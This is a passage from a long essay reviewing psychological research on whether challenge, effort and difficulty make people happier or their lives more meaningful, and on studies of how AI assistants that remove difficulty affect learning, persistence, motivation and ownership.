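An honest assistant that harshly criticizes a weak chapter will probably upset the novelist for an afternoon. Psychologists have some evidence on whether it also makes her life less happy. If challenge usually makes people happier, policy D sacrifices little of her happiness, but if it mostly makes them miserable, the policy's defenders have to show that its benefits outweigh the unhappiness.

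The studies measure different things. Momentary pleasure is how good a person feels at a given moment, and life satisfaction is their judgement of how their life is going as a whole. Both are forms of happiness. Meaning is the sense that what they do matters and has a purpose. In *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate add psychological richness, which comes from varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. Spending three years on a novel that nobody publishes might score badly for pleasure and well for richness. But in surveys that Oishi and Westgate report from nine countries, people who had to choose between a happy, a meaningful and a psychologically rich life most often chose the happy one in every country, and only about 7 to 17 per cent chose the rich one.

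### The paradox of hedonism

In his *Autobiography* (1873), John Stuart Mill describes a breakdown he had at twenty. He had based his happiness on reforming the world, but one day he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and realised that he wouldn't. He concluded that people become happy only by caring about something other than their own happiness, such as an art or the happiness of others, and that they stop being happy when they ask themselves whether they are.

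Henry Sidgwick, who named the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), denied that the pursuit of pleasure has to fail. He thought a sensible hedonist would put pleasure out of her mind some of the time. For example, she can decide to go climbing on Saturday because she expects to enjoy it, then concentrate on the rock instead of her enjoyment while she climbs.

Some experimental evidence supports Mill. In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (2011), Iris Mauss and colleagues had some women read an article about the importance of happiness before watching a film clip. When the clip was happy, these women felt less happy than women who hadn't read the article, apparently because their own reactions disappointed them. The experiment measured pleasure over only a few minutes, so it doesn't show that people who value happiness have worse lives.

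The paradox gives people a reason to have aims other than happiness, but those aims needn't be difficult. Someone can become absorbed in feeding the ducks, for example. The paradox also applies only to a person pursuing her own happiness. An AI could aim at her happiness without making her think about it, much as a good host does for a guest.

### Flow

In the 1970s the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed rock climbers, chess players and others who put great effort into activities that brought them little money or fame. They described a gratifying absorption in which they forgot themselves and lost track of time. He called this state flow, and proposed that people enter it when a task is challenging and they believe they have the skill to cope. In his theory, people become anxious if the challenge is too great for their skill and bored if it is too small, so the task has to become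 harder as they improve to keep them absorbed.

On this theory, if an AI cared only about how much the woman enjoyed writing and couldn't produce that enjoyment directly, it would still give her something hard to do, but it would have to find the right level of difficulty.

In *The challenge–skill balance and antecedents of flow*, Fong and colleagues (2015) pooled 28 studies and found that this balance of challenge and skill correlated moderately with flow and weakly with intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Clear goals and a sense of control also correlated with flow, so balance is one condition among several.

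Even the moderate correlation between flow and the balance of challenge and skill may be inflated. Csikszentmihalyi counted that balance among the nine characteristics of flow, so a study that uses a questionnaire based on his list partly correlates balance with itself. The direction of cause is also unclear. A writer may decide she has the skill for a chapter because it is going well. Flow also isn't the same as pleasure. People deep in a task hardly notice how they feel, and often say only afterwards that they enjoyed it.

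### Easier games that people preferred

Experiments that assign people to different levels of difficulty can settle the direction of cause. *Is Difficulty Overrated?* (2017), by Lomas and colleagues, reports a large set of these experiments that went against the theory, covering more than 20,000 sessions of an online educational game. Players could leave at any time, so how long they kept going was a reasonable sign of how much they wanted to play. In the first experiment, with 10,472 sessions, the researchers randomly assigned some players a difficulty level and let others choose. The easiest games were the most motivating for players who had no choice, while moderately difficult games were the most motivating for those who chose.

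Choosing a challenge may make it enjoyable, but the players who picked a moderate level weren't a random sample. They may have been better at the game or keener on it from the start. A better test would give each chooser's level to a randomly selected player who had no say. If the choosers still played for longer than others of equal skill, the choice would be the likely cause.

Other evidence does suggest that the reason for doing something matters. In *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*, Sami Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012) found that challenge was linked to enjoyment mainly when people were pursuing a goal in something they did for its own sake. This fits the climbers and chess players, who had all chosen their pursuits, unlike visitors to a website who are faced with hard fractions.

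Novelty could also explain part of what people like about difficulty. The later levels of a game are usually harder, but they also have new scenery and rules, so a player who enjoys them might be enjoying the novelty rather than the difficulty. In the second experiment, with 5,065 sessions, Lomas and colleagues varied novelty and found that a moderate amount appealed to players most.

In their third experiment, with 6,511 sessions, players were more motivated by close games. Difficulty can make a game close, but difficulty and suspense are different things. In *Suspense and Surprise* (2015), the economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica measure suspense by how much a person's beliefs about the outcome are about to change. It increases with the variance of what she will believe a moment from now. Suppose two players are level and the next point decides the match. Each has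 a 0.5 chance of winning, which is about to become 0 or 1, so the variance is 0.25. If instead one player has a 0.95 chance, and the next point will move it to 0.9 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 0.0025, a hundredth as large. The calculation doesn't depend on how hard the game is, so two six-year-olds playing snap can feel as much suspense as two grandmasters playing chess.

People will even give up some feeling of competence for suspense. In a later experiment by Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Baland Jalal, *Enjoying the Possibility of Defeat* (2015), players could return to one of two games, and most preferred the one whose result had been uncertain, though they had felt more competent at the other. This supports leaving people a chance of losing, at least in games, but doesn't show that they enjoy the loss.

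How long people play probably matters as well. A newcomer who fails in the first minute has little reason to stay, and she loses nothing by winning easily. Someone who has played every evening for a year no longer finds the easy levels new and knows she will beat them. Flow theory could therefore be right about long-term players and the game experiments right about newcomers. Lomas and colleagues recommend that designers of educational games make them easy and interesting. This is good advice for a game that has two minutes to interest a bored pupil, but a person deciding how to spend her forties needs other evidence.

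The activities that hold people's attention also aren't always the ones that make them happy. In a report on Americans' leisure by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the psychologist Laurie Santos says that effortful activities often make people happier than idleness, but people tend to choose the easier option because they mispredict what they will enjoy. Television and films made up about 70 per cent of leisure time in the survey the newspaper describes. Santos adds that effort helps especially when it brings people together, so some of the benefit may come from the company. Still, if she is right, the level of difficulty that keeps people playing longest may not be the best one for their happiness.

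### Effort as a cost and a source of value

Difficulty is a property of a task, while effort is how hard a person works at it. People usually work harder as a task gets more difficult, but they stop trying when it is hopeless or the reward is too small. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that people and other animals treat effort as a drawback but also value things more because of the effort they take.

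There is plenty of evidence that animals and people tend to avoid effort. Rats learn to avoid the arm of a maze that takes more work, and people accept smaller rewards to get out of mental exertion. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies of 4,670 people in 29 countries to find out how effort feels. All the studies used the same questionnaire, in which people rate a task for effort and frustration, among other things. For each extra point of effort, negative feeling rose by 0.85 points on average.

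David and colleagues looked for exceptions and found almost none. Effort was unpleasant for people with and without a university education, on varied and repetitive tasks, and whether or not people controlled how they did the work. It was somewhat less unpleasant in Asia than in Europe or North America. They also checked whether very low effort was unpleasant, as it might be if people were bored, but found no clear evidence that it was.

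Millions of people choose to play chess, even though it takes hard thinking. David and colleagues suggest that players enjoy it despite the effort, because winning, improving and feeling competent outweigh the unpleasantness of thinking hard. Their data can't rule out that some effort is pleasant, since the questionnaire measured frustration but not delight, and a chess player may feel plenty of both. Researchers or employers also set most of the tasks. David and colleagues doubt that this explains why effort felt unpleasant, because features that should make work more enjoyable in itself, such as variety, made no difference.

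Pleasure may come after effort. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) rewarded some of their 194 participants according to how much effort they put into a task, then gave them another task with no reward. After exerting themselves, these participants showed more activity in the muscle that produces a smile. This fits the older idea of learned industriousness, that when effort regularly leads to reward, effort itself comes to feel like a sign of good things. If so, a taste for challenge would depend partly on upbringing, and a person whose AI had rewarded her just as well for doing nothing might never acquire it.

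Inzlicht and colleagues list other ways in which effort adds value. People who work hard to join a group like it more than people who got in easily. People are more careful with money they have earned than with a windfall, and they give more to a cancer charity if they expect to run five miles for it than if they expect a picnic. Psychologists explain some of this as effort justification, in which people decide that whatever they worked for must have been worth it. But rats, pigeons and locusts also value food more when it follows hard work, and locusts presumably don't justify their choices to themselves. Food may simply seem better after something unpleasant.

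None of these effects requires the work to be enjoyable while it lasts, and work can be meaningful without being pleasant. *Against frictionless AI*, a 2026 article by Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, grants that effort may be unpleasant but argues that difficulty often makes life meaningful. The psychologists Campbell and Inzlicht report that harder tasks feel more meaningful up to a point, and that people dislike tasks they are bound to fail. An AI that relieved people of every hard task might therefore give them more pleasure from hour to hour but make their time feel less meaningful.

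People differ in how much meaning they draw from effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort* reports five studies with 3,323 people, including students and military veterans, and finds that this tendency is a stable trait. People who score higher on it also report more meaning in life and more life satisfaction. The link with meaning is partly a product of the scale, which includes the statement "When I try my hardest, my life has meaning." The link with life satisfaction is more informative, but it may arise partly because satisfied people find it easier to see the point of working hard. The research also gives little reason to think that more effort would improve the life of someone who scores low.

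### Things people make themselves

A woman who writes her own novel will probably value it more than an identical one from an AI. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, tested the same idea with plain storage boxes, which some of their 52 students assembled and others only inspected. The builders bid an average of 78 cents for their box, and the others bid 48 cents. The builders also rated how much they liked their box higher, at 3.8 out of 7 compared with 2.5. Every box was the same, so the builders weren't bidding more for a design that suited them.

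In a second experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes and bid about 23 cents for their own work. Other people offered 5 cents for the same origami and 27 cents for pieces that experts had folded. A separate group who also folded origami guessed that a typical student would pay about as much for their work as they would. They seem to have misjudged how much others would value it, so the novelist has a reason to seek an honest reader.

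Norton and colleagues then tested what happens when people's work is wasted. They put 118 students in pairs, gave each student a small Lego set, and had them bid on both their own set and their partner's.

| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

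Only the students who had built a set and left it standing bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Those who took theirs apart had handled the bricks for longer, so extra time and contact can't explain the effect. They no longer had a finished set, though they could have rebuilt its dozen pieces in a minute or two.

In the last experiment, 39 people assembled storage boxes, and the researchers told some of them to stop two steps before the end. Those who stopped early bid 59 cents on average for their boxes, while those who finished bid $1.46. Norton and colleagues conclude that labour leads to love only when people complete the task. This goes a little too far, because the experiment had no group with ready-made boxes, and people may still have valued a box they had partly built more than a ready-made one. The average bid of 48 cents for ready-made boxes in the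 first experiment is not a useful comparison, because people who finished their boxes bid nearly twice as much in the last experiment as in the first.

Being told to stop is also different from failing. These people knew they could finish the box, whereas a novelist who abandons her book may have discovered that she can't finish it. Her disappointment would probably be greater, and people tend to brood over tasks they failed to complete. *Interest and effort in learning and performance* offers the broader explanation that people mainly avoid unnecessary or wasted effort and don't mind effort as such. That would account for the dismantled Lego, and would also mean that an AI can spare a person much of what is unpleasant about a challenge by helping her finish.

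Norton and colleagues measured how much people would pay for an object and, in one experiment, how much they liked it. They didn't ask whether the builders had enjoyed the work or whether it had made their lives better, and people can be very attached to something they didn't enjoy building.

### Failing and what comes after

If finishing matters so much, one way to help people might be to give them only tasks they can complete. The psychologist Carol Dweck tested a version of this in *The Role of Expectations and Attributions in the Alleviation of Learned Helplessness* (1975). She worked with twelve children whose performance collapsed whenever they failed. Over 25 sessions of arithmetic, half of them always succeeded at the problems they were given. The other half mostly succeeded but sometimes failed, and after each failure the experimenter told them they should have tried harder.

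When Dweck tested the children afterwards, those who had only ever succeeded still did much worse after a failure, while the others maintained or improved their performance. Weeks of success had apparently done nothing to prepare the first group for failure, which is a serious warning for anyone who would arrange for a child to always succeed out of kindness.

The experiment had only twelve children, though, and one group had both practice at failing and an explanation of it, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The explanation was also crude. "Try harder" helps a child who gave up too soon, but it is bad advice for one who is using the wrong method, and cruel to one whose problem is too hard for her. Later work on how pupils think about ability has found more modest effects. When David Yeager and colleagues (2019) taught some 12,000 American pupils in a short online lesson that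 ability can grow, the grades of lower achievers rose by about a tenth of a grade point. Both studies measured performance at school, so neither shows that the children became happier, though a child who can get a sum wrong without despair is presumably better off.

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver followed 2,398 American adults for several years and asked which of 37 kinds of adversity they had ever been through, including bereavement, serious illness, violence and disasters. People who had been through some adversity were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives than people who had been through a great deal or people who reported none. Recent misfortunes also seemed to affect them less.

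Seery and colleagues found the same pattern in a laboratory in 2013. People with a moderate history of adversity coped better with putting a hand in icy water than people with none or a lot. *Strength Through Adversity* (2017), by Larissa Dooley and colleagues, reports a similar result among breast cancer survivors. But in other research, more adversity is simply worse. Vincent Felitti and colleagues (1998) asked more than 9,000 adults about abuse and troubled homes in childhood. The more kinds of adversity people had experienced, the more likely they were to have suffered depression or attempted suicide, and no amount appeared beneficial.

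Both sets of findings may be true, since childhood abuse is an especially damaging kind of adversity. There are also reasons to doubt the benefit. People who say that nothing bad has ever happened to them are unusual, and may differ from others in what they remember or are willing to report. People who cope well may also forget their smaller troubles. Seery and colleagues also fitted a curve to their data, and Uri Simonsohn (2018) showed in *Two Lines* that such curves can reverse direction even when the true relationship only levels off.

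Even a solid result would be little evidence about policy D, because nobody chooses bereavement as a challenge and undergoing it takes no skill. The study does suggest that a sheltered life isn't reliably the most satisfying one. But an AI couldn't use it to decide how many of a person's novels should fail, and it gives no support to arranging misfortunes for people's benefit.

### Minutes and lifetimes

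Most of these experiments last less than an hour, so they are poor evidence about anything that takes years to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman learning the piano feels two points worse than neutral for each of her first 200 hours and three points better for each of the next 2,000. Her total is 5,600 points. Watching television for the same 2,200 hours, at one point an hour, would have given her 2,200. A researcher who tested her in the first month would conclude that learning the piano makes people unhappy. If she quit after 200 hours, that conclusion would be right in her case, because she would have lost 400 points when television would have given her 200. Whether a long challenge makes someone happier overall can thus depend on whether she sticks with it, which neither she nor an AI may be able to foresee.

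The people in these experiments also return to their ordinary lives afterwards. An easy game is a rest for someone who has spent the day at a demanding job, but it might feel quite different to someone who has nothing demanding to do that day or the next. Iso-Ahola and Baumeister (2023), in *Leisure and meaning in life*, describe leisure as ranging from the deeply engaging to the trivial, and say that people look to it for purpose, value, efficacy and self-worth. Someone who gets these from her work doesn't need her leisure to provide them. No experiment has yet removed all difficulty from a group of people's lives for ten years and compared them with people who lived as usual.

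Studies that follow people for years avoid some of these problems, but researchers usually can't assign anyone to a harder life. Healthy, confident and well-off people can take on more challenges and would tend to be happier anyway. It also isn't enough to ask people at the end whether the struggle was worth it. A woman who has spent ten years on a novel has a strong motive to say yes, for the same reason that people think well of a club that was hard to join.

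## What happens when AI assistants remove the difficulty

Nobody has run the experiment over ten years, but AI assistants make short versions possible. Researchers give one group an assistant that can do the hard part of a task and have another group work alone. Then they take the assistant away and compare how well the two groups do on their own.

When an AI does the hard part, a person can lose skill, enjoyment or achievement, but not necessarily all three. A physicist who uses a calculator may get worse at long division, yet her discoveries are no less an achievement. If an AI writes a chapter that a novelist was dreading, she may have a better week and learn plenty from writing the others, but she can't count the AI's chapter as her achievement. Exam scores measure only skill, and boredom ratings measure only enjoyment.

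### Desirable difficulty

The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call a difficulty desirable if it slows learners down at first but later helps them remember more or use what they know in new situations. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* gives examples such as spreading practice over time, mixing different kinds of problems, recalling material from memory, and producing an answer before seeing one.

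Suppose a student has twenty French words to learn (the numbers here are invented). If she rereads the list for ten minutes, she knows 18 words right away and 6 a week later. If she instead spends the time covering the translations and testing herself, she knows 14 right away and 11 a week later. She decides how to study the next list at the end of the ten minutes, when rereading looks like the better method.

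Students in real classes have mistaken ease for learning. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from classes that required active work, but felt they had learned less. They took the effort as a sign of failure and the smoothness of a lecture as a sign of learning. An AI's answer is smoother than most lectures. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* argues that when such an answer is easy to read, learners take that as proof that they understand it, and so stop planning and checking their own work.

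But many difficulties teach nothing. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) separates effort on the skill a student is trying to learn from busywork such as formatting and looking things up. This is close to Hirji's distinction between the difficulties of writing poetry and the chores that kept Judith from it. The paper also cites research on productive failure, in which students attempt a hard problem before anyone shows them the method. This approach improves learning by about 0.36 standard deviations on average, and by about 0.58 when teachers follow the design closely.

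### Assistants that hand over the answer

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, one with a version that withheld answers, and one without AI. According to Brcic and Frljic, students with the ordinary chatbot did better while using it, but then scored about 17 per cent worse than the group without AI on an exam where no one had a chatbot.

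Adults who already have related skills can also learn less when an AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a code library that was new to all of them. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python weekly for at least a year (InfoQ, 2026). Each completed two coding tasks, either with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Those with the AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. Anthropic, where the researchers work, compares the gap to nearly two letter grades. The AI saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

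The largest gap was in questions about debugging, and the engineers' mistakes may explain it. The Decoder reports that those who worked by hand ran into many more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand the library. So the AI removed a desirable difficulty as well as an annoyance. Engineers who asked it only conceptual questions still learned, but they chose to use it that way and may already have been keener to learn.

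The loss isn't inevitable, even with an ordinary assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a game in which players try to hold more discs. An AI improved their play while they had it, but afterwards they were not reliably better or worse than players who had never had it. They rated their own success more highly, an illusion that research on desirable difficulty would predict. The players who did best with the AI tended to do worst without it. The exception was a group who thought aloud on at least 40 per cent of their turns, and who later held 1.78 more discs per game than players who had never had the AI.

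### Tutors that improved learning

The second chatbot in the Bastani trial used the same model as the first but gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Students who practised with it did about as well on the exam as students with no AI, so withholding answers prevented the harm but didn't improve scores.

In a randomised study of undergraduate physics by Kestin and colleagues (2025), cited by both Brcic and Frljic and Favero and colleagues, students with a carefully engineered AI tutor learned more than twice as much as students in an active-learning class, and in less time. The comparison is demanding because students usually learn more in active classes than in lectures. For scale, Brcic and Frljic put the benefit of a good human tutor at about 0.79 standard deviations, though few students have ever had such a tutor.

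Another success casts doubt on the idea that people learn through effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI that showed them high-quality examples. They put in less effort than others while practising, but later wrote better letters without help than people who had practised with a web search or with personal feedback from human editors. The paper also describes a study in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without the AI.

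These tools differ from the harmful ones mainly in which step they leave to the learner. The ordinary chatbot solved the problem the student was supposed to be practising. The guarded tutor left that step to the student, and the cover-letter tool showed users what a good letter looks like, which gave them something to aim for in writing their own. The learners' purposes may matter too. A physics student with an exam coming has a reason to use a tutor to learn, while someone who only wants to finish a worksheet may as well take the answer.

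Brcic and Frljic turn this into a rule for teachers. They would keep AI out of a student's first hard attempt and final test, allow hints and examples in between, and treat effortlessness as a warning that the AI is doing the wrong part of the work. Their advice on when to use AI fits the evidence better than their warning about effortlessness, since people who practised cover letters found it easier and learned more. A novelist could likewise learn a lot from an AI that shows her three ways to open a chapter, if she then writes the next opening herself.

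The overall effect of all this on education is uncertain. Kewenig and colleagues mention records from a large American university, where grades in courses exposed to AI did not change significantly after ChatGPT arrived. They also warn that publication bias and differences in method make an overall verdict premature.

### Giving up and getting bored

People who have had help may also stop trying sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI had the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend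 on their answers.

| Experiment (participants analysed) | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. When they instead tested everyone before the AI appeared, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

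Some of the skipping that Liu and colleagues attribute to lower persistence may reflect weaker skill. They treat skipping as a measure of persistence separate from ability because wrong guesses weren't penalized. But people without the AI had just worked through a whole set of problems themselves. People who had used the AI missed that practice, so they had more reason to think the next problem was beyond them.

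In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as people who had no AI. People who said they had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent, although they had received no more help than the people without AI, who solved 77 per cent. So people who ignore an AI probably do better anyway, and those who ask it for answers may do worse anyway, even though the groups had scored similarly on three easy problems at the start. These comparisons therefore don't establish that hints are harmless or that answers do harm.

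Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. People who never struggle also don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so it's unclear whether the effect would wear off by the evening or build up over years of daily use.

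A similar change in expectations could make ordinary work less enjoyable. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe four online experiments with 3,562 people. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others worked alone on both. Using ChatGPT improved the first piece of work but not the second. When people switched from ChatGPT to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2025), although they also felt more in control.

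People enjoyed the task they did without the AI less, but they may have enjoyed having its help with the performance review, so they might not have been happier if they had never used it. AI also doesn't always reduce motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students became more motivated when teachers used AI. A student who gets feedback she can act on has more to look forward to in the next exercise, whereas an office worker who goes back to writing emails without AI has only lost a convenience.

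It also matters which part of the work the AI does. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* concludes that workers can be less satisfied and produce worse work if they have only a passive role in the early creative stage. These effects may be worse for stronger writers. Someone who loves inventing plots and hates proofreading would lose much of her enjoyment if an AI invented the plots, but perhaps none if it did the proofreading.

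### When the AI is available but unused

AI can change how a person's work feels even if she refuses its help. For *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students taking an introductory MATLAB programming course. Six said that knowing an AI could do the assignment made their own effort feel less worthwhile. One of them, who found coding exciting, called it "kind of demoralizing" that an AI could do in seconds what took her so long. Some also felt this way when classmates used AI, particularly if those classmates got better marks for less work.

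A different complaint, reported by eight students, was that using the AI made them feel less accomplished. Those who had relied on it more described a greater loss. A student who debugs her program by hand can therefore feel no less accomplished, even if having the AI available makes her wonder whether she should have spent the evening studying calculus.

Five of the 13 students said AI spared them the frustration of being stuck, and one enjoyed his personal projects more with it. Twelve valued learning through effort but felt tempted to avoid the effort. Seven of these kept to limits that they thought protected their learning, such as using AI only to check finished work. The other five used AI in ways they thought were bad for them. One of these five expected to fail the course without AI but also believed she would learn more by working alone.

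A sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common these reactions are. The interviewer also showed them a one-minute video of an AI writing code before asking about their motivation, which probably made the comparison more vivid than it normally is.

A feeling of accomplishment is also imperfect evidence of achievement. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how much they had contributed to work done with an AI. In another study they cite, people remembered less accurately after a week which ideas had been theirs, especially if they had mixed their own work with the AI's. The novelist could forget that the AI suggested a plot twist and sincerely feel proud of it. On an account like Bradford's, her achievement depends on what she competently brought about, which a questionnaire about pride can't measure.

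### Putting friction back

Some designers have tried to restore part of the effort through friction, which is effort or delay that a designer leaves in a tool or adds to it. Experiments on friction so far mostly involve short pieces of writing, and they measure how people feel about the work more often than what they learn from it.

One of the gentlest designs changes where an AI puts its advice. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that attaches each comment to the words it is about. A writer can ask it to find verbs in the wrong tense and get a note at each one. Writers using it made more targeted revisions than people using a chat window and felt more control over the text and more ownership of it, though they also had to think harder. The tool finds the sentence for the writer and lets her decide what to do with it. Someone who only wants the tenses corrected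 would presumably prefer the AI to correct them.

Kewenig and colleagues added planning steps to an AI writing assistant. Before it would draft anything, the assistant asked users to specify their message, reader and aim, and then to choose how to break the task down. The 297 participants each wrote two workplace briefs with AI, and about half had the planning steps for the first one. That group's first briefs scored 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale in the main measure, which used an AI judge. Human raters who read a fifth of the briefs found a larger difference of 0.44 points. The group's advantage persisted in the second brief, when nobody had the planning steps, and its members also gave the AI clearer instructions.

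People who used the panels spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. They also found the work more demanding, and rated the AI as less helpful and themselves as less in control. For some, the extra time may have been wasted, since 37 per cent of those who had used the panels simply pasted in the wording of the task on the second brief, not much less than the 44 per cent of the others. In a survey three days later, which only 159 participants answered, 65 per cent of those who had used the panels remembered what their first brief had been about, compared with 46 per cent of the others. The lasting benefit was greater skill at directing an AI. Everyone had an AI for both briefs, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone had become better at writing alone.

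More intrusive designs interrupt every exchange. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with six obstructive ones, and alone.

| Version | What the user had to do | Sense of ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.0 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the answer | 3.0 |
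| User Echo | Draft an answer before the AI gave its own | 3.0 |
| Timer Lockout | Uncover the answer again every 15 seconds | 3.2 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence at a time | 3.4 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get back about half as many | 3.9 |
| Elenchus | Respond to questions, since the AI gave no answers | 4.3 |
| No AI | Write alone | 4.7 |

Every obstacle increased people's sense of ownership, even the pointless one of holding down four keys. One participant explained that when the answer kept disappearing, "I just wrote it myself." Ownership can therefore rise because the AI has become too awkward to use, which is a poor reason to add an obstacle. The evidence that Elenchus helped is stronger, because people also recalled about 78 per cent of what they had written with it, compared with 38 per cent for the ordinary chatbot. But they recalled 88 per cent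 of what they wrote alone, and all six obstructive versions took longer on average than writing alone. For a paragraph that needs no research, people who want ownership and a good memory of the text are better off writing without the chatbot.

Participants disliked some kinds of effort much more than others. Several thought Think Multiplier required too much effort for what it returned, and one complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another padded requests with strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum length. The questions in Elenchus helped people who were still working out what they thought, but they only delayed and frustrated a participant who had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it.

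Friction can also wear people out. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI that presented its ideas normally, then with every second word missing, then one word at a time, and finally as cryptic metaphors. Some responded well, picking keywords out of the broken text, coming up with their own ideas while they waited, and treating the metaphors as puzzles. Two saw the friction mainly as an obstruction, and one of them gave up at the metaphors. Kocaballi and colleagues call this friction fatigue, but they saw it in only one person, and the metaphors always came last, so he may have been tired or may just have disliked the metaphors.

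They recommend letting users switch friction off, partly because people tend to abandon tools that trap them. The advice is sensible, since anyone can open another chatbot, but it limits what friction can do. The designer who most disliked the obstacles had copied the AI's ideas word for word when there were no obstacles, and she would presumably be the first to switch them off. Optional friction will probably work best for people who want to do the work but need help resisting the shortcut, like the students who used AI more than they thought they should.

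### The argument against frictionless AI

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht give the most general argument for keeping some difficulty. They argue that friction makes life more meaningful, helps people learn and strengthens their relationships. They think a moderate amount is best. They also fear that people who rely on AI will get less satisfaction from effort and so rely on it even more.

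An obvious objection is that the same argument would condemn washing machines and spellcheckers. They answer that those machines remove tedious work that teaches people little, while AI also removes the useful part of intellectual work, because someone can go from a vague idea to a finished essay without thinking much. This is a fair description of asking AI for answers but a poor one of asking for hints or using the physics tutor, so the argument counts against a way of using AI more than against AI itself.

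Their evidence is also uneven. They base the claim that AI harms learning on a single preprint about essay writing, although the trials in mathematics and programming now support it better. On meaning, they cite a finding that people want as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose by an AI. Like the experiments with storage boxes, this shows that people are attached to what they make, but the writing may still be mediocre.

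Other researchers have found an inverted U too. *Too much, too little, or just right?* reports two experiments on eudaimonic well-being, psychologists' term for a sense of purpose and personal growth. People reported the most well-being when they shared the work with an AI, and less when either they or the AI did most of it. If that is right, some people would find their work more meaningful with more help. The curve doesn't show who they are, and the same assistant might remove too much difficulty for one writer and too little for another.

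Zohar and colleagues apply the argument to loneliness, which they compare to hunger. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it makes people call a friend or accept an invitation, and an AI companion may soothe it so well that they don't. The researchers make an exception for people who can't act on their loneliness and only suffer from it, such as an 85-year-old widow with no living family or friends.

They make a similar exception at work for people late in their careers, who have already learned to persevere and can use AI to save time. But age and seniority are only rough guides to who should get this exception. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial programmed regularly, yet those who used AI still learned less about an unfamiliar library. Brcic and Frljic apply their rule to each skill separately, which works better. A surgeon who retires at 65 and starts her first novel has already learned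 to persevere, but she is a beginner at writing dialogue and will remain one if an AI writes it for her.

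## Whether a challenge still counts when an AI could do it

A retired surgeon who learns to write dialogue is learning something an AI can already do. If the AI could write a better novel than hers in a few minutes, her effort is optional. It may even start to look like make-believe, as if she were carrying water from a well to a house with taps.

On most accounts of achievement, including Hurka's and Bradford's, a person's achievement is no smaller because a machine could have done the work. Dunkle and von Kriegstein measure difficulty by comparing a person with others, so hardly anything would be difficult by their measures if those others included AIs. But they compare people with people, just as we judge sprinters against other runners rather than cars.

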